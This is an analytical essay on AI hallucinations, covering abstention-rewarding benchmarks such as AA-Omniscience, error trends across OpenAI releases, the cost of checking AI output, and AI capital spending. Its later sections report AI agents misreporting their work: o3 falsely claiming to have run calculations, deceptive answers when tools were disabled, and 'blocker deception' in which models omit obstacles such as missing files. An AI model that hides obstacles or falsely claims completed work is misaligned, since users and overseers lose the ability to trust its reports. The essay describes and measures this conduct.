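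*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule can favor abstaining below a confidence threshold without ensuring that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Developers have to train that ability, and a fixed penalty in training teaches only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training a model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states while largely preserving its general abilities.

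### Tests that now charge for mistakes

Two months after OpenAI's paper, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test along the lines the paper recommended. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects from tax to Python libraries. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. All but three of the models tested at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones.

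The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines unusually, as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, reports a rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5. Since GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, it was wrong on about half of all the questions.

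A one-point penalty is mild enough that a model can still score well if it answers enough questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch despite a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. OpenAI's own advice did not quickly change its flagship model either. In April 2026, seven months after the paper, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test, at 57 per cent, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that it gave wrong answers more often than its peers and admitted ignorance less often.

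The results for late 2026 are much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the top score has risen from barely above zero to 54, set by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, compared with a low of 17 per cent in April.

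The ranking still depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Fable leads if there is no penalty for wrong answers, and Carbon leads if each one loses a point. With a three-point penalty, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

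Laboratories have adopted the idea too, at least in part. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which a wrong answer also counts as minus one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality.

OpenAI had asked for more than this, arguing that a few extra tests would have little effect while the main ones still rewarded guesses. Changes to the main tests have barely begun. Artificial Analysis still lists GPQA, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know". The closest thing to a reform of an existing test is Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the firm Harvey, which now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

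### Would anyone use a chatbot that abstains?

Tangermann reported that Wei Xing objected to OpenAI's remedy on commercial grounds. Xing argued that companies would not want to adopt it because users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and because measuring uncertainty takes extra computing power. Tangermann's article cites no survey or trial of users, although its headline uses the word "finds."

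Xing's first premise is plausible as an account of what users like, since developers encountered a preference for direct answers when they tuned the models. His figure is shakier. He supposed that ChatGPT might admit ignorance 30 per cent of the time, and thought that users would soon leave, but how often users hear "I don't know" depends on what they ask. The 52 per cent in OpenAI's table comes from SimpleQA's hard questions, and somebody who wants a recipe or a cover letter would meet far fewer refusals. Google was willing to build a model that holds back on hard questions. Gemini 4 Argon's score and hallucination rate imply that it declined, or only partly answered, about half of the AA-Omniscience questions or more. Testing Xing's argument would require evidence of whether users have left Gemini as a result, and nobody in this debate has produced it.

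The second premise holds for only some methods. The safeguard in the Nature experiment multiplies the work because it needs two answers and a judgement, where an ordinary chatbot gives one answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers and then allowed it to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor tested, even though the model wasn't told what threshold to use. The model evidently had a usable signal already. The training method for explicit confidence targets also needs no separate system to decide when to abstain, so most of the extra computation should happen during training rather than on each query.

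OpenAI also argues in its post that a model needs much less computation to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. For example, a small model that has not learned Māori can decline a question in Māori. The first AA-Omniscience results are consistent with this, since Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate. Tangermann ends his article by predicting that guessing "will always remain a far more economical and affordable option", but later evidence gives little support for the claim that the cost difference will be large or permanent.

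Xing made an exception for systems that run critical business operations, where a mistake costs more than the extra computing. For ordinary chatbots, the remaining difficulty is choosing the threshold. Altman said in 2023 that a model would need to learn when its user wants creativity and when accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. The company has to decide for them, and the level of caution that suits a question about an elevator's load limit would be tiresome for a question about an acronym.

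## Does unreliability undermine claims about what AI will soon do?

In his May and September 2025 articles, Tangermann suggests that false answers weaken the case for the AI industry's promises. He never states this as a formal argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from remarks in both.

1. The leading models still state falsehoods as fact.
2. The problem is growing, or at least persisting, as models improve.
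3. A system that people cannot trust on facts loses much of its usefulness.
4. The promise that larger models will be both powerful and dependable therefore has weak support, and so does the spending based on it.

Tangermann's wording is more cautious than this list. In September he wrote that language models "may be a dead end" for reliable factual knowledge, which is a narrower claim than calling AI a dead end, and he attributed the view behind it to "some experts". He also wrote that the industry must keep reckoning with the problem while "it justifies tens of billions of dollars in capital expenditures", but he did not call the spending a mistake. He came closest to the conclusion in May, when he wrote that the trend "challenges the industry's broad assumption" that scale makes models more powerful and reliable.

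Nobody in the debate denies that leading models still state falsehoods. The other steps are open to dispute.

### Did errors grow as the models improved?

The May article relies mainly on OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025. On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, an earlier reasoning model, and o4-mini about three times as often. Tangermann does not mention that o3 also gave more correct answers than o1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the models, includes both results. The last three rows below follow from its figures.

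| PersonQA, per 100 questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | 31 | 26 | −12 |

A model can give more right answers and more wrong ones if it declines fewer questions. o1 seems to have declined more than a third of the questions, and o3 fewer than a tenth. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right ones and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". The additional questions o3 answered were probably the harder ones, so its worse record on them doesn't mean that it knew less than o1.

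Whether o3 was an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does. It gave 12 more right answers for every 17 more wrong ones, so it was the better model only if a wrong answer did less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That may be true in a trivia game, but not when a journalist is checking a politician's biography.

The result for o4-mini is different, because the model gave fewer right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI had expected this of a smaller model with less knowledge of the world. The result is therefore poor evidence for the claim in Tangermann's headline that AI hallucinates more as it gets smarter.

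Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2 and a fellow at Harvard Business School, disputed the New York Times report behind Tangermann's article. He told Axios for *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that a reasoning model "guesses over and over" until it has a satisfactory answer, and that it hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate". His explanation fits the difference between o1 and o3, but it works less well for reasoning models in general, since o1 was one too and had the lowest hallucination rate of the three.

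The same fact counts against one explanation in the Times report, which The Star reprinted, that a model working in steps can go wrong at each step and the errors compound. With twenty steps and an independent 2 per cent chance of error at each, about a third of attempts would contain an error. But o1 also worked in steps. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh told the Times that models trained by trial and error focus on one task and "start forgetting about others". Such forgetting could help explain why o3 did worse at summarising news articles, but o3 recalled more facts than o1 on PersonQA. OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the results.

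The upward trend did not last. In August 2025, a month before Tangermann's second article, OpenAI released GPT-5 and tested it with web browsing on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked them up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of claims containing an error was 65 per cent smaller for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3, and that 78 per cent fewer answers contained a major error. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* gives the error rates per claim as 4.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 12.7 per cent for o3. The measurements are rough because human reviewers agreed with the grader on only 75 per cent of claims, though OpenAI found that the grader was usually right when they differed.

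Other tests gave mixed results. When OpenAI had the models write biographies of notable people, again with browsing, 1.0 per cent of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 5.7 per cent of o3's. On SimpleQA, without the web, GPT-5 was wrong 40 per cent of the time and o3 46 per cent, and both got almost the same share right. The results probably differ because a model writing a biography can leave out whatever it is unsure of, while each SimpleQA question has one specific answer.

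Tangermann's September article mentions GPT-5 in only one sentence, where he says that OpenAI claimed fewer hallucinations but users were "largely unimpressed". He also repeats that experts have found hallucinations getting worse as models become more capable, though by then this was no longer true of OpenAI's main model.

Progress since then has been uneven. According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's tests on prompts that imitate ChatGPT conversations, the share of false claims was 1.1 per cent for GPT-5, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that, by the company's measurements, answers with at least one factual error were about 68 per cent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

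GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations that users had flagged for an earlier model's mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against treating error rates on such hard cases as rates in everyday use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists a score of 4.2 per cent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but that appears to measure the model's misleading claims about its own abilities, not errors about the world.

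In November 2026 OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses more. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported the change in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). On AA-Omniscience, the test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, the new model's hallucination rate was 59 per cent, up from 50 per cent for its predecessor. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11 per cent. These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they can't be compared with the percentages in earlier paragraphs.

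GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and Carbon 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, yet one model's hallucination rate is more than five times the other's. This gap is hard to explain if errors simply grow with intelligence, and easier to explain if they depend on what each developer rewards in training. Tangermann was right that the problem persists, but his claim that it grows as models improve fits a few releases from the spring of 2025 better than later ones.

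### Rarer errors can still get through

A lower error rate helps less if the remaining errors are harder to spot, as Axios warned in May 2026. Even people who know AI well can miss them. Benj Edwards, a journalist who covered AI, lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented. The New York Times found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

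The share of claims that mislead readers is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that readers miss. Suppose that readers miss about 80 per cent of false claims, roughly the share of wrong advice that people followed in Shaw and Nave's experiment. With o3's error rate of 12.7 per cent, about 10 claims in every 100 would mislead them. With GPT-5's rate of 4.5 per cent, at most 4.5 in every 100 would, even if readers missed every error. For readers this credulous, the drop in the error rate therefore outweighs any increase in missed errors caused by smoother prose.

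A careful editor could be worse off with GPT-5. If she used to catch 80 per cent of o3's false claims, between two and three in every 100 got past her. With GPT-5, more would get past her if she now caught fewer than about 44 per cent. The figures come from different settings, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that Axios's warning applies most to people who used to check well.

Checking also takes time, and Axios adds that it can use up the hours a tool saves. Pratik Verma made the same complaint in the New York Times. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, checking an AI's draft takes C hours, and a share q of drafts are so bad that the person has to start again. With the AI, the task takes C + qH hours on average, ignoring the time needed to give instructions, so the AI saves time only when:

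C < (1 − q) × H

If a task takes ten hours by hand and half of an AI tool's drafts are useless, the tool still saves time on average as long as checking a draft takes less than five hours. If checking takes ten hours, the tool never saves time, however good the drafts are. Verma's point therefore holds for work that is slow to check, but an unreliable system can be very useful where checking is quick. Tangermann's claim that hallucinations greatly undercut the technology's usefulness leaves out this difference.

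### When a computer does the checking

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all the checking. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. OpenAI published both versions a week later with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

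Lean rejects a proof with an invented step, however confident its wording. A model could therefore fail hundreds of times and still be valuable if it succeeded once, because the failures would use computing time but would not mislead anyone. In the formula above, q can be close to one when C is close to zero.

A model can be very good at mathematics and still be unreliable on obscure facts. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. GeekPark reports that its successor solved seven of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in a test by the research group Epoch AI, beating a record of three. Yet these two models have hallucination rates of 50 and 59 per cent on AA-Omniscience.

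Tangermann's May article also reported experts' warnings that each new model might improve less on the last, and that training on AI-generated text "could have disastrous consequences" as developers ran out of human writing. Going by these results, improvement has not slowed in the way those experts feared, at least in mathematics.

Most work is not like mathematics, though. According to GeekPark, Epoch AI found no clear improvement over the previous model in automating real research tasks. Being able to check the work well also doesn't guarantee that it will be good. The developer Theo Browne had GPT-6.2 Astra work on rewriting a compiler, a program that translates code, in another programming language. The model ran for seven days without improving anything, and made the compiler 56 per cent slower while trying to shrink it. Browne lost time and money, but he was not misled, because he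 could measure the damage.

### When nobody checks

In April 2025 a customer-support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, told several customers that they could no longer use the product on more than one computer. The chief executive explained on Reddit that there was no such policy, but The Star reports that some customers cancelled their accounts. The bot answered customers directly, so they received an error that an employee could have quickly caught.

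AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and their users often see only a final summary, which may be false. In 2025 the research company Transluce found that o3 had falsely claimed to have done calculations on an external MacBook Pro, Futurism reported.

OpenAI tried to train this habit out of GPT-5 by giving it tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting that. In one test, researchers disabled the models' browsing tools or made them return errors. OpenAI classified 61 per cent of o3's responses as deceptive, against 11 per cent of GPT-5's. When the researchers asked about images they had removed, the rates were 87 per cent for o3 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.

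Some of the progress since then has reversed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two tests its newest models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The heading for this behaviour in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is "Blocker Deception". GeekPark gives the figures for Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
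|---|---|---|
| Obstacle not mentioned | 11.09% | 22.28% |
| Broken search tool | 7.58% | 23.00% |

Every task in these tests includes an obstacle, so the rates don't measure how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI also found that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

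An omission of this kind is not a hallucination in the usual sense, because the model may not have stated anything false, but it can be more harmful. A user who doesn't know that a file was missing has no reason to look for it or discard the result. For work that people hand over and do not review, this is strong evidence for Tangermann's claim that unreliability limits usefulness.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman called the models very smart but conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make them nice to work with.

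### Capability and profit

Tangermann's phrase "tens of billions of dollars" was already low in 2025 and is now far too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), though not all of it was for AI. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft and up to $145 billion by Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion.

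By late October 2026, those four companies and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

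The argument reconstructed from Tangermann's articles treats the industry's promises and its spending together, but whether AI is capable is a separate question from whether the investment will pay off. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A high rate of wrong guesses about obscure facts is a reason to doubt that such a system is dependable, but only a weak reason to doubt that it can do difficult work, and the mathematical results are strong evidence that it can.

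Profit also depends on price. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. According to GeekPark, Astra's better-scoring successor cost $8 and $40 in November, when Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon at a promotional $2 and $10. Customers gain from this competition, but the companies must sell much more to recover what they have spent. AI could therefore become as capable as its makers say and still be a poor investment for some of them.

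Unreliability matters to investors mainly because checking AI's work costs money. Axios observed in 2025 that raising money for the next big model requires ever bigger promises, such as agents replacing workers. An employer who replaces a worker with an agent but pays someone to review everything it does saves much less than the worker's salary. Tangermann's objection therefore applies most to spending that depends on agents working unsupervised. It applies less where customers want drafts they would read anyway, or code they can test cheaply.
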